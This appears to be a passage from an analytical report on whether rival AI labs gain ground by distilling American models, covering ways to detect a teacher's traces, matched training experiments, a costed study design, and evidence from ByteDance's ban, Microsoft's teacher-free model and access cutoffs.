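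A positive result would therefore be strong evidence, but a negative one would not clear the lab. The test also requires the student's probabilities, so it works better on the open-weight models from Moonshot and DeepSeek than on models that a lab offers only as a paid service.

### How a model can look distilled by accident

Even a small share of AI text on the web could affect a model. Suppose a lab pretrains on 20 trillion tokens, and chatbots wrote one in every thousand. The model would then train on 20 billion tokens of chatbot text, as much as the whole fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. That text would come from many chatbots and would not concentrate on useful skills, but the model could still learn common phrases, typical mistakes and the name "ChatGPT" from it.

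Public datasets are a more direct way for a model to pick up another model's traces. UltraChat, which Sun and colleagues used, consists of conversations that ChatGPT wrote, and anyone can download it. A lab that fine-tunes on UltraChat has distilled ChatGPT in the loose modern sense without opening an account or sending OpenAI a prompt. Its model would carry clear traces of ChatGPT, but OpenAI would have no record of the lab.

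Traces of one model can also reach another through a third. When Rawat and colleagues tested the final version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek's R1, which had come out two months earlier. If R1 had learned from o1, QwQ could have picked up some of o1's traits without Alibaba using an OpenAI model.

The same researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and the closest matches were R1 and the QwQ preview. It is more likely that all three share something with o1, whose hidden traces the researchers couldn't include, than that OpenAI distilled its Chinese rivals. The researchers also had no good earlier version of GPT-OSS for comparison, so they used the very old GPT-2. Few people would take this result as evidence of distillation, but many would have done so at once if the suspect had been a Chinese model and the closest match an American one.

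### Separating copying from contamination

The dates of a model's training data can rule out some innocent explanations for its resemblance to ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so earlier web text contains almost no chatbot replies. Researchers could pretrain one small model on text from before that date and another on recent text, then compare how closely each resembles ChatGPT. The difference would show how much resemblance comes from web text alone. Investigators could then judge whether a model suspected of distillation resembles ChatGPT more than its web data can explain.

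Researchers can also look for traits of a teacher so new that little of its writing has reached the web. Claude Fable 5 came out a few weeks before Kimi K3, when Moonshot had presumably finished collecting K3's pretraining data. If K3 shared a habit with Fable 5 that earlier Claude models lack, the habit probably came directly from Fable 5. The American agencies that accuse Moonshot of using Fable 5 haven't published such a comparison.

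Researchers can also compare a finished model with its own base version. Contamination enters mostly in pretraining, so it should appear in both versions, while a lab's deliberate use of a teacher in fine-tuning would appear only in the finished model. For R1, V3's base model would be a more natural reference than the older model Rawat and colleagues used. But their method can fail when other fine-tuning separates the two versions. With one set of students, replacing an already fine-tuned reference with a base model cut the method's accuracy for one teacher from 100% to zero.

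Hidden reasoning traces would be better evidence. Customers who follow OpenAI's rules never see o1's full reasoning, so hardly any of it should be on the web. OpenAI has these traces and could use them to repeat the test on R1. If R1 predicted them much better than it predicted other models' reasoning of equal quality, web contamination would be a poor explanation for the difference. The comparison would need to include models that learned to reason by themselves, such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, because two models that solve the same problem well may reason alike.

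### From a trace to an amount

This kind of evidence can show that a lab trained on a teacher's replies, especially if it comes from a planted mark or the provider's logs. It is much less useful for showing how many replies the lab used. Rawat and colleagues saved a copy of one student after every 16 training examples, and their method identified the right teacher after only 32 examples. A clear match could therefore come from training on a few dozen examples or a few million.

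Some measures rise with the amount of training. Lee and colleagues had a model rate how closely other models' replies resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model to imitate such replies. On one set of prompts, its rating was 3.55 after one pass through the data, 3.98 after two and 4.22 after three. But on another set, it was already 4.81 after one pass. To estimate from a rating how much teacher text a model was trained on, researchers would first have to train similar models on known amounts and rate them on the same prompts.

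The logged-reply test could give a better estimate. Suppose a logged reply comes first among ten in 11.5% of cases instead of 10%. To find out what share of the logged replies the student trained on, the provider needs to know how often a reply comes first when the student definitely did train on it. If the answer is $q$, the share is

$$\frac{0.115 - 0.10}{q - 0.10}$$

The student trained on half of the replies at $q = 13\%$ and on a tenth of them at $q = 25\%$. To estimate $q$, the provider would have to train its own model on some of the replies, and the estimate would depend on the model's size and on how much further training followed. Even a rough estimate would improve on the present counts, which don't distinguish the replies a lab trained on from those it threw away.

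Even an estimate of how much training data came from a teacher model would not show how much ability that data added. Yu and colleagues trained a second copy of their financial model without DeepSeek's help, by giving it hints about its own mistakes and training it on its corrected answers. In every repetition of the experiment, it scored as well as the copy that had learned from DeepSeek, so the model could have reached the same score without DeepSeek's replies. No test for a teacher's traces could have revealed this. The experiment covered only one narrow skill, which the American model was already good at.

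## Experiments that train matched models with and without a teacher's outputs

Yu and colleagues could tell that DeepSeek's replies had added nothing to their financial model because they had trained a second copy without those replies. Researchers call this a matched ablation. They train several copies of one base model on the same prompts with the same computing power, and change only the source of the answers. If one copy scores higher by more than chance would explain, the source of the answers caused the difference.

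### Choosing the control

Suppose a model scores 40 on a test before training. It scores 60 after training on Claude's answers, 59 after training on an open-weight model's answers and 57 after training on its own correct answers. Training on Claude's answers raises the score by 20 points, but a lab that lost access to Claude would switch to the open-weight teacher and lose one point.

The control model should therefore be trained with the follower's best alternative to the teacher's outputs. The experiment then directly measures the $D(1-r)$ term in the formula for months erased. If the control has nothing in place of those outputs, the experiment measures only the full loss, $D$, and $r$ has to be guessed.

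A poor control can greatly exaggerate the benefit of distillation. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) calculate that distilling a DeepSeek model into one with 8 billion parameters takes about 622 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 1.26 million hours to train an ordinary model of that size, and they call distillation more than 2,000 times as efficient. But the student was Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already pretrained, so the 622 hours came on top of the 1.26 million. A lab without the teacher would not have to repeat the pretraining, but only find another way to do the last stage.

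Experiments that give every copy "the same computing power" also need to define whose computing power counts. In the calculation by Wani and colleagues, the teacher takes 97% of those 622 hours to write the examples, and the student takes about 21 hours to learn from them. If a follower buys the examples, that 97% runs on the provider's chips. A fair experiment would give every copy the same amount of the follower's own computing power and report the price of the teacher's answers separately.

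### What imitation achieved in 2023

An early experiment suggested that distillation was a poor way to catch up. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's replies and similar text. Human raters at first found the models competitive with ChatGPT, but the models had learned its confident style without its accuracy. On tests of knowledge and coding, they improved little or not at all unless their training data had covered the same kind of task.

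Distillation has changed a good deal since the 2023 experiments. Student models are now often trained, instead of on chat replies, on long worked solutions whose final answers a program has checked. Their base models were trained on much more mathematics and code, so a few examples may be enough to bring out abilities they already have. The datasets are also larger, and the one DeepSeek used to distil R1 was more than 25 times the size of the largest in the 2023 experiments.

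### Copying R1 or learning by trial and error

DeepSeek ran the best-known modern comparison for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its technical paper on the model. It took Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and trained one copy by reinforcement learning alone, on mathematics, coding and science problems. This copy trained for over 10,000 steps with 512 attempts in each, or more than 5 million attempts. DeepSeek fine-tuned another copy on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and gave it no reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages:

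| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 25.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 17.0 |

A very capable lab trained a mid-sized model with a long run of reinforcement learning, and the model still performed far worse than a copy trained on a stronger model's answers instead. This is good evidence for those who accuse rivals of catching up through distillation.

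But the result depends heavily on the size of the student. R1-Zero, which started from DeepSeek's much larger V3 base, reached 77.9% on the same AIME test by reinforcement learning alone. That is 31 points more than the 32-billion-parameter model scored with the same method, and more than the distilled copy scored. DeepSeek also says that its early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Reinforcement learning from scratch seems to work much better in large models, so a teacher should be most valuable to small models and less valuable to the leading Chinese labs, which train very large ones.

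Neither copy had all the training a lab would normally give it. The reinforcement-learning copy had no fine-tuning on its own correct answers, and the distilled copy had no reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek says could have improved it substantially. The experiment compares distillation with reinforcement learning, but a follower would use both.

R1-Zero's result may also be flawed, because V3's training data included web pages containing OpenAI's answers. DeepSeek checked this with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. So a model can learn to reason better by trial and error without training on o1's traces, though Qwen2-Math-7B's pretraining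 data may still have included ordinary ChatGPT replies.

A student model may need very few examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5-32B base on R1's answers to 920 old AIME problems, about a thousandth of the number DeepSeek used, and found that this could beat reinforcement learning from scratch. If the first thousand examples produce most of the gain, distillation is powerful, but cutting it off would be less effective, because a lab could collect a thousand examples before anyone noticed or pay experts to write them.

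### Frontier teachers and free ones

The experiments that come closest to the present dispute use American commercial models as teachers. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on the worked solutions of three of them. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on the harder MATH. In a separate part of the work they used an open-weight teacher with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the student's scores in percent:

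| Training examples | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's solutions | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's solutions | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's solutions | 54.8 | 14.8 |
| Open 7B model's solutions | about 57 | 15.2 |

Training the student on the commercial models' solutions, rather than on answers alone, added about 50 points on GSM8K but only 1 to 5 on MATH. The measured benefit of distillation can therefore vary widely by test, even with the same teachers and student.

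The 50-point gain also comes mostly from seeing worked solutions at all. A model that scores under 1% on school arithmetic has probably not learned to set out an answer in the expected form, and any clear set of examples might fix that. Both datasets include human-written solutions, and training on those would have been a better control.

The last row is the most informative. A free model small enough to run on a single chip taught the student about as well as Claude, GPT and Gemini did. By using it, a lab without access to those frontier models would have lost nothing on GSM8K and about a point on MATH. This shows how far the estimate can fall with a better control, though the comparison needs some caution because the open teacher's results come from a different part of the paper, and DeepSeek made that teacher by distilling R1.

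Allouah and colleagues also found that summaries of the commercial models' reasoning improved the student, but less than full solutions did. A provider that shows customers only a summary therefore reduces the benefit of distillation without removing it.

#### A Chinese company's test of Claude

*PassNet* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the Chinese company Baidu used Claude's outputs to train a Qwen model to write compiler passes, rules that rewrite a neural network's operations so that they run faster. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried 4,476 training problems twice each, with up to 50 rounds of editing and testing. Baidu kept 3,899 records of its better attempts and fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on them.

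The student's score rose from 0.139 to 0.371, on a scale where about 0.1 means nearly complete failure and the teacher, Claude, scored 0.448. That closed three-quarters of the gap between them. The student's code ran correctly in 49% of cases, up from 12%. Just as the accusers describe, a few thousand records of an American model's agentic work gave a Chinese model most of a skill it lacked.

Baidu wanted to show that its dataset was useful, so it compared the trained student only with its untrained self, not with a student trained on examples from another source. The student could have produced its own examples. Before training, it solved 7.5% of the test problems. A rough calculation from that rate suggests it would have needed about 52,000 attempts to produce 3,899 correct examples, nearly six times as many attempts as Claude made, and the examples would have covered mostly the easier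 problems. Baidu could also have used GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model that scored 0.240. We don't know how much of Claude's contribution either substitute would have recovered.

#### Swapping the teacher

*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 was essential as a teacher. The researchers had been fine-tuning models on records of GPT-5's work to teach them to carry out machine-learning research. For the test, they had a weaker open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, attempt the same 555 tasks. This was more wasteful than using GPT-5, as filters removed about 3,900 of Qwen's 6,000 attempts. Training on the remaining 2,100 still improved the students overall, but the gains were uneven across tasks. Qwen did not have to write the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a follower could also do without a frontier model to write them.

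*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train students to use software tools, on material that a teacher had helped to write. Replacing Google's Gemma-4-31B with Qwen3-32B as the teacher made little difference, except on one test where the smaller student scored 6.4 points lower and the larger student scored 0.2 points higher. Both teachers are open-weight models of about the same size, so the result is weak evidence of what Claude would have added.

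### Stronger models as teachers

Whether a follower needs access to frontier models depends on whether better models make better teachers. Evidence on QwQ-32B, an old model that Lambert and Brand say is still hard to beat as a teacher, suggests that they don't always. The OpenThoughts project, which ran more than a thousand controlled experiments on training data for reasoning models in 2025, found that QwQ-32B taught students better than DeepSeek's R1 did, although R1 scored higher on the tests.

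Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, examined the idea that a small student cannot learn from a teacher that is too far ahead. They repeated earlier experiments on mathematics with Qwen2.5 students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and compared the results with each student's score before distillation, which earlier researchers had not done. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, so the earlier studies had largely been comparing how much harm it did. Alibaba had already fine-tuned these models well, and further fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions may have damaged what they knew.

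They then picked 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers scored, on average, over 30 points higher than the students. Distillation now helped consistently on 10 or 11 of them, depending on the pair of teachers. When the two teachers differed a lot in ability, the stronger one's students did as well as the weaker one's or better. This suggests that a follower benefits from a frontier teacher on skills where it is far behind, which agrees with Lambert's concession about research physics.

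Kajitsuka and colleagues traced most of the stronger teacher's advantage to the number of problems it solved, rather than to better explanations. When they restricted both teachers to problems that both had solved, much of the advantage disappeared. A follower with a weaker teacher can compensate, up to a point, by querying it more often. This doesn't help with problems the weaker teacher never solves, which may be the ones that separate frontier models from the rest.

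### After reinforcement learning

Almost all these experiments stop after fine-tuning. A frontier lab would then run a long stage of reinforcement learning, which could preserve the teacher's contribution or erase it.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports both outcomes. Its researchers fine-tuned a student on answers from one of two open-weight teachers, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8, and then applied reinforcement learning. They also tried reinforcement learning without any teacher's answers first. These are the scores on CL-bench, a test of how well a model learns from material in its prompt:

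| Fine-tuned on | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.7 | 16.9 |
| GLM-5.2's answers | 19.8 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.8's answers | 22.8 | 24.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, the student taught by Qwen3.8 scored three points higher than the student taught by the other model. After reinforcement learning, the gap was only a tenth of a point, but the student that had learned from neither teacher was still almost eight points behind, so having a teacher mattered much more than which of the two it was.

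On a second test, with tasks less like those in training, the choice of teacher still affected scores after reinforcement learning. The student first trained on Qwen3.8's outputs scored 13.8, and the one first trained on GLM-5.2's scored 9.1. A teacher's advantage may therefore persist in skills that the later training does not cover. Nobody tested whether starting with the student's own correct answers would have worked as well, which is the comparison that matters most to a follower.

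A better start can also save time without changing where the model ends up. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) trained a small Nvidia model on its own answers, collected in several ways. The three versions solved 8.8%, 19.9% and 20.8% of very hard problems at least once in 64 tries. After reinforcement learning, they had almost converged, at 33.3%, 31.0% and 33.6%. But the fastest version took 28 steps to reach a level that the untrained base model reached in 68.

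Comparing only the final scores would miss this saving. It might save a lab with plenty of chips a few days. A lab with few chips might have to stop training early, and then the better start would give it a better model. The experiment used no outside teacher, so it also shows that a lab can improve its starting point considerably by choosing its own model's answers more carefully.

### From small experiments to a frontier lab

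Most of the students in these experiments have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and the financial model that Yu and colleagues trained has about 120 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Small models gain less from reinforcement learning alone, which makes a teacher look more necessary than it would be to Moonshot. But they also have more difficulty learning from a strong teacher, which makes the teacher look less useful than it would be. DeepSeek's results suggest that size can have a very large effect on the gains from reinforcement learning alone, though the two models compared, Qwen-32B and V3, differ in much more than size.

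The tests also favor distillation, because researchers tend to choose a skill that the teacher has and the student lacks, as Baidu did, then train and test on the same kind of problem. An index averages many skills, including ones the follower already has, so a gain of 10 or 50 points on one test could raise the index by a point or two.

Weak controls also exaggerate the benefit. When researchers included a real alternative, such as the student's own answers or an open-weight teacher, most of the frontier teacher's advantage usually disappeared. This partly supports the skeptics, but only for skills the alternative source already had. None of these experiments compares a frontier teacher with the best substitute on the long agentic tasks where American labs are furthest ahead.

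Other omissions make the benefit look too small. Each experiment covers a single round of training, so none can measure gains that compound from one model to the next. The researchers also give every copy a finished training recipe, so the results leave out any research time a real follower would save by studying Claude's answers.

### A decisive experiment

A better study would train five versions of each base model:

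| Source of example answers | The situation it represents |
|---|---|
| None | The lab loses its teacher and replaces it with nothing |
| The model's own checked answers | The lab relies on itself |
| Human experts | The lab buys its data |
| An open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo | American companies close their paid services to the lab |
| The newest Claude or GPT model | The lab distils |

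After fine-tuning, every version would get the same full course of reinforcement learning, on the same tasks and the same number of chips. The researchers would record each version's scores throughout, to measure any time saved as well as differences in the final scores.

These experiments would need training sets of several sizes, for example 1,000, 30,000 and 800,000 examples. The smallest is close to the 920 examples that helped Qwen-32B, and the largest matches DeepSeek's set. If most of the benefit comes from the first thousand examples, the millions of exchanges Anthropic counted matter much less than they seem to. Experts would supply only the smallest set, because the larger ones would cost too much.

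Each version should also get its own budget for small trial runs, since the best way to train on one source may work poorly for another. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a student trained on every action in a teacher's records did worse than one trained only on the edits to files. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that one published remedy for the capacity gap seemed to work largely because its inventors used different training settings. The number of trial runs each version needs would also be useful to know, because it would give some idea of the research time a teacher saves.

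The tests should be private and cover the skills in a broad index, including long software tasks. They also have to be large. *The Frontier Must Grow* reports that a student trained on a bigger model's records solved 23 of 46 programming tasks on average, against 20 for its base model. A difference that size could easily be chance, even after three repetitions. Researchers would need about 1,600 tasks to reliably detect a gap of 5 percentage points between two models that each solve about half the tasks, or somewhat fewer if both models attempt the same ones.

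The main result would be the gap, in index points, between the version taught by the frontier model and the best of the other four. Chhabra's 18-month estimate implies that distillation added 8 to 12 points after allowing for substitutes. If the study found a gap of one point, compounding would have to explain nearly all the rest of Chhabra's figure. A gap of six points would make it hard for skeptics to argue that losing access would barely matter. Dividing the gap by the frontier's speed would convert it to months.

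Two additions would be worth making with the smallest models. In one, the researchers would use the finished students to help train a second generation, to see whether the gap grows. In the other, they would remove the teacher partway through training. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, has a design they could borrow for this. Two copies of the model start from the same 2,000 answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat, then go through reinforcement learning that mixes in more of the teacher's answers. One copy keeps those answers to the end, while the other gradually drops them as it improves, which is a small version of the cutoff Millidge has in mind.

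If the base models were trained on web pages full of ChatGPT's answers, even the version trained without a teacher has learned from a rival's outputs. The Olmo models would be a good choice at the smaller sizes because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training data, which can be checked for such answers.

### The cost

Researchers can estimate the study's cost from DeepSeek's published accounts. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $202,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and the cost of a run rises roughly with the number used. The estimate can leave out pretraining, which cost DeepSeek about $6 million according to Scientific American, because the study could start from models that anyone can download.

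With the five sources and three doses, there are 11 combinations to test. The estimate assumes three repetitions of each at 8 and 32 billion parameters. At the size of V3 it assumes two repetitions of the six most important combinations. Labs now use much more reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, so the largest runs get ten times its budget:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 33 runs at 8 billion parameters, $44,000 each | $1.4 million |
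| 33 runs at 32 billion parameters, $175,000 each | $5.8 million |
| 12 runs at the size of V3, $2 million each | $24 million |
| 1,000 expert examples, ten hours each at $200 an hour | $2 million |
| 4 billion tokens from the frontier teacher, at a guessed $25 per million, plus long prompts | $0.5 million |
| Private tests and staff (a guess) | $3 million |
| Total | about $37 million |

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Long agentic tasks are expensive to run, and the estimate excludes trial runs. Without the largest models, the total would be about $13 million. Fine-tuning costs almost nothing by comparison. Three passes through 4 billion tokens would take about 2,000 chip-hours for a model the size of V3, or roughly $4,000, using Wani and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed.

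### Who could run it, and under what terms

The full study is too expensive for most university groups, but not for a government or a leading AI company. Anthropic could run it most easily, because it owns one of the teachers and can train on Claude's answers without anyone's permission. It could also include the hidden reasoning that distillers try to extract, and measure how much more that reasoning helps a student model than ordinary replies do. Its unpublished research on the "significant uplift" from distillation must already contain some version of this comparison. OpenAI could do the same with its own models. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if the company published its design in advance and let an outside party control the tests.

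CAISI already tests Chinese models and would be a more neutral choice because it has no product to sell, but Congress or the Commerce Department would have to give it the chips. The Allen Institute has the training system and the experience, though its Olmo models are much smaller than V3.

Moonshot or Alibaba could run the most relevant version of this experiment by retraining one of its own models without the outputs of American models, using the actual training recipe at full scale. But to publish the result, the company would have to admit that it had those outputs.

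The contractual limits on training competing models are a problem for everyone except the providers. Academics have published small experiments with both companies' models, as Allouah and colleagues did with a 3-billion-parameter student. A study that taught a V3-sized model to do Claude's best work would be much harder to describe as harmless, since the student might compete with Claude.

Researchers could avoid the restriction by using an open-weight teacher, but that would leave out the most important version of the experiment, in which the teacher is a closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic could instead give written permission if the researchers agree to release the scores and delete the trained models.

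## Labs that abstain from distillation or lose access to it

ByteDance reportedly forbids its researchers to distil rivals' models, and Microsoft says it built a reasoning model without another lab's outputs. Other labs have lost access to models they wanted to keep distilling. How these labs fared afterwards is evidence of how much distillation helps, though they also differ from their rivals in many other ways. A more direct test would be to retrain Kimi K3 without any replies from American models, but nobody is likely to do that.

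### ByteDance's ban

The fullest account of ByteDance's ban on distilling rival models comes from the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang, who relied on anonymous people familiar with the company's deliberations. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarizes it in English. In April 2023 ByteDance introduced checks on its use of OpenAI's service, and its model team barred GPT-written text from the training data. The company later measured how closely a sample of its own models' answers resembled GPT's, partly to catch data annotators who had secretly used GPT.

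The rule did not work at once. In *反蒸馏* ("Against distillation"), Hu (2026) reports that after the leak about Project Seed in December 2023, a ByteDance spokesperson said the team had used GPT-generated data for annotation early in the project and removed it from the training data around mid-2023.

Luo's sources say researchers in ByteDance's Seed lab tried three times to reopen the question of distillation. After DeepSeek released R1, some proposed adding replies from closed American models to the training data to improve Seed's reasoning. Around the end of 2025, as American labs installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not buy, more researchers argued that better data could make up for worse chips. After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, they suggested distilling only open-weight models, which ByteDance could run on its own servers without fake accounts. Zhang Yiming,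 ByteDance's founder, refused that as well. Seed may still distil ByteDance's own models.

Zhang's refusal is better supported than the rest of this story. The Information heard about it from two employees who attended the meeting, and the Chinese outlet The Paper had its own sources inside the company, as The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation* also reports. Hu notes that only one outlet reported the three debates. Anthropic has accused several other Chinese labs of distillation but not ByteDance, which lends the account some support, although Anthropic could not tell from its records whether a lab had trained on open-weight models.

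### How far behind the abstainer is

ByteDance's ban on distilling rival models seems to have put it at a disadvantage. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has been overtaken by several smaller Chinese labs that, unlike ByteDance, Anthropic accused of distillation. Hu reports that in August ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that the gap between its language models and the leading foreign ones had widened somewhat. Zhu Wenjia, a senior executive at ByteDance's Seed, has called distillation the simplest route for a lab that only wants to release a strong model quickly. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* adds that Seed's management admits it is significantly behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

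The comparison between ByteDance and Moonshot is better evidence for the accusers than most comparisons between labs. ByteDance has a weaker language model than Moonshot despite having more money, staff and computing power, so a shortage of chips can't explain the gap. But Moonshot may have made better decisions about architecture and training, and one pair of companies isn't enough to separate the effect of those decisions from the effect of distillation.

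ByteDance's success in video complicates the comparison further. Its Seedance 2.0 video model is among the best in the world, although ByteDance reportedly trained it on H20s, the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. So ByteDance can reach the frontier with weaker chips in video but not in language. Distillation could explain the difference if ByteDance's rivals use it mainly for language. But Qi thinks ByteDance has a structural advantage in video because it owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, which give it data and knowledge of users.

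ByteDance's lag also puts a ceiling on what distillation can have done for China as a whole. If every other Chinese lab had abstained too, China would still have had ByteDance's model. Suppose ByteDance trails the frontier by ten months and Moonshot by four. Distillation then cannot have erased more than

$$10 - 4 = 6 \text{ months}$$

of the American lead. For Chhabra's estimate of an 18-month lead without distillation to be right, ByteDance would have to be at least 18 months behind. The ceiling holds only if ByteDance has really abstained and has gained little from AI text on the web or from research that distillation helped its rivals to do.

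None of these reports gives ByteDance's lag in months. Pekingnology says that ByteDance's flagship language models have had little visibility on international leaderboards, which makes them hard for outsiders to judge. CAISI or Epoch AI could estimate the lag by testing ByteDance's best model alongside Moonshot's. This would cost far less than a matched ablation and would not require private records.

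### Microsoft's reasoning model

Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026 and said it had trained the model without distilling another company's models. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) argues that a model that imitates a teacher remains tied to the teacher's design and adapts poorly to new situations. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token.

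*Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the training. Microsoft pretrained a base model on 30 trillion tokens, mostly written by people. It then used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. Each generated its own reasoning and was rewarded for correct solutions and working code. Finally, Microsoft fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' outputs and gave it another round of reinforcement learning. Interconnects considers this recipe closer to the one for DeepSeek's R1 than to the one for V4.

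On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0%, against 93.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 99.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft also says its model matched Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. But DeepLearning.AI found that the model trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in graduate-level science and agentic coding, based on Microsoft's own figures. Nobody outside Microsoft had published a test of the model at that time.

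These results fit the idea that a teacher model matters little in mathematics, where R1-Zero had already learned by trial and error, and matters more in agentic work. They also fit the simpler explanation that Microsoft was new to building reasoning models and had not yet caught up in the harder fields.

Outsiders have only Microsoft's word that it used no teacher model, and it has not published a full list of its datasets and suppliers. Its training data also included hundreds of billions of web pages, some of which probably contained chatbots' replies. Microsoft had also learned a good deal from rivals' models by training its earlier Phi models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the people who did that work presumably remembered what they had learned.

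The larger difficulty is that Microsoft has plenty of chips. If its account is true, a rich lab can get fairly close to the frontier without a teacher model. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs need distillation because they are short of computing power, and Microsoft's success does not contradict that.

### Earlier attempts to cut labs off

American companies have tried several times to cut off Chinese labs' access to American models. OpenAI began blocking traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based.

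The access restrictions imposed by OpenAI and Anthropic provide little evidence of how Chinese labs would perform without distillation, because the labs found ways around both. The gap on Epoch AI's index was only about 3 points in January 2025, six months after OpenAI cut off access, and Anthropic counted millions of exchanges with Chinese labs after its own ban. A before-and-after comparison would mostly measure the effect of switching to resellers.

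When a lab hides its models' reasoning, rivals lose part of what they could distill. OpenAI hid the full traces of its reasoning models from the start, and Google later withdrew Gemini's. The gap on Epoch's index widened again during 2025, as one would expect if the traces had been valuable. But rivals could still get final answers, summaries and sometimes reconstructed reasoning, and DeepSeek had already published a way to train reasoning models without a teacher model, so losing Google's traces should have mattered less.

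The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a cleaner cutoff. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, so ordinary resellers had no access to sell. It made no model of the same class generally available until it launched Fable 5 on June 9. If followers could only copy, the best Chinese model of early summer should have been no better than about the level of older Claude and GPT models.

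Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, about five weeks after Fable 5's launch. Axios reported that K3 came close to Fable 5 on Epoch's index and beat it in a test of front-end coding. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so they probably favor K3.

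Moonshot therefore got close to a model that it had hardly any time to learn from. This is evidence that a follower can approach a new American model without distilling it first, although older Claude models may still have helped K3.

### Comparing labs before and after a cutoff

A lab's lag can grow after a cutoff for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. To allow for this, researchers could compare the change in its lag with the change at labs that had no teacher to lose. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If $B$ is the average lag before the cutoff and $A$ the average lag after it, then

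$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{distillers}} - B_{\text{distillers}}) - (A_{\text{abstainers}} - B_{\text{abstainers}})$$

Suppose the distilling labs' lag grows from four months to eight after they lose access to the teacher model, while ByteDance's grows from nine to eleven. Faster American progress and harder tests might have added two months to every lab's lag. The other two months of the distilling labs' increase would be the estimated effect of losing access. This method assumes that without the cutoff, both lags would have changed by the same amount.

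If distillation matters a lot, the distilling labs should fall behind by more than ByteDance does, especially in agentic coding and other skills they allegedly took from Claude. The labs that lost the most access should fall behind the most. The effect should be delayed, because labs can keep training on replies they have already stored. If distillation matters little, ByteDance and the distilling labs should fall behind by about the same amount, or not at all.

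### The wider gap in late 2026

By early December, no Chinese model was among the top ten on Artificial Analysis' index. The highest-scoring Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 and 15 behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, according to Qi.

American companies made distillation harder over the same period. In the spring, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to a commentary from Fudan University. By autumn, OpenAI was banning accounts in bulk and Anthropic had introduced its stronger safeguards. The Chinese labs may have fallen back because they lost access to the American models, but the timing alone does not establish this.

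The timing doesn't fit most of that explanation. Artificial Analysis had already scored Kimi K3.1 Pro by October 27, so Moonshot must have collected much of its training data before the strictest measures took effect. Earlier measures, such as OpenAI's in July, may have had some effect on the model. No Chinese flagship model trained largely under the new conditions has come out yet.

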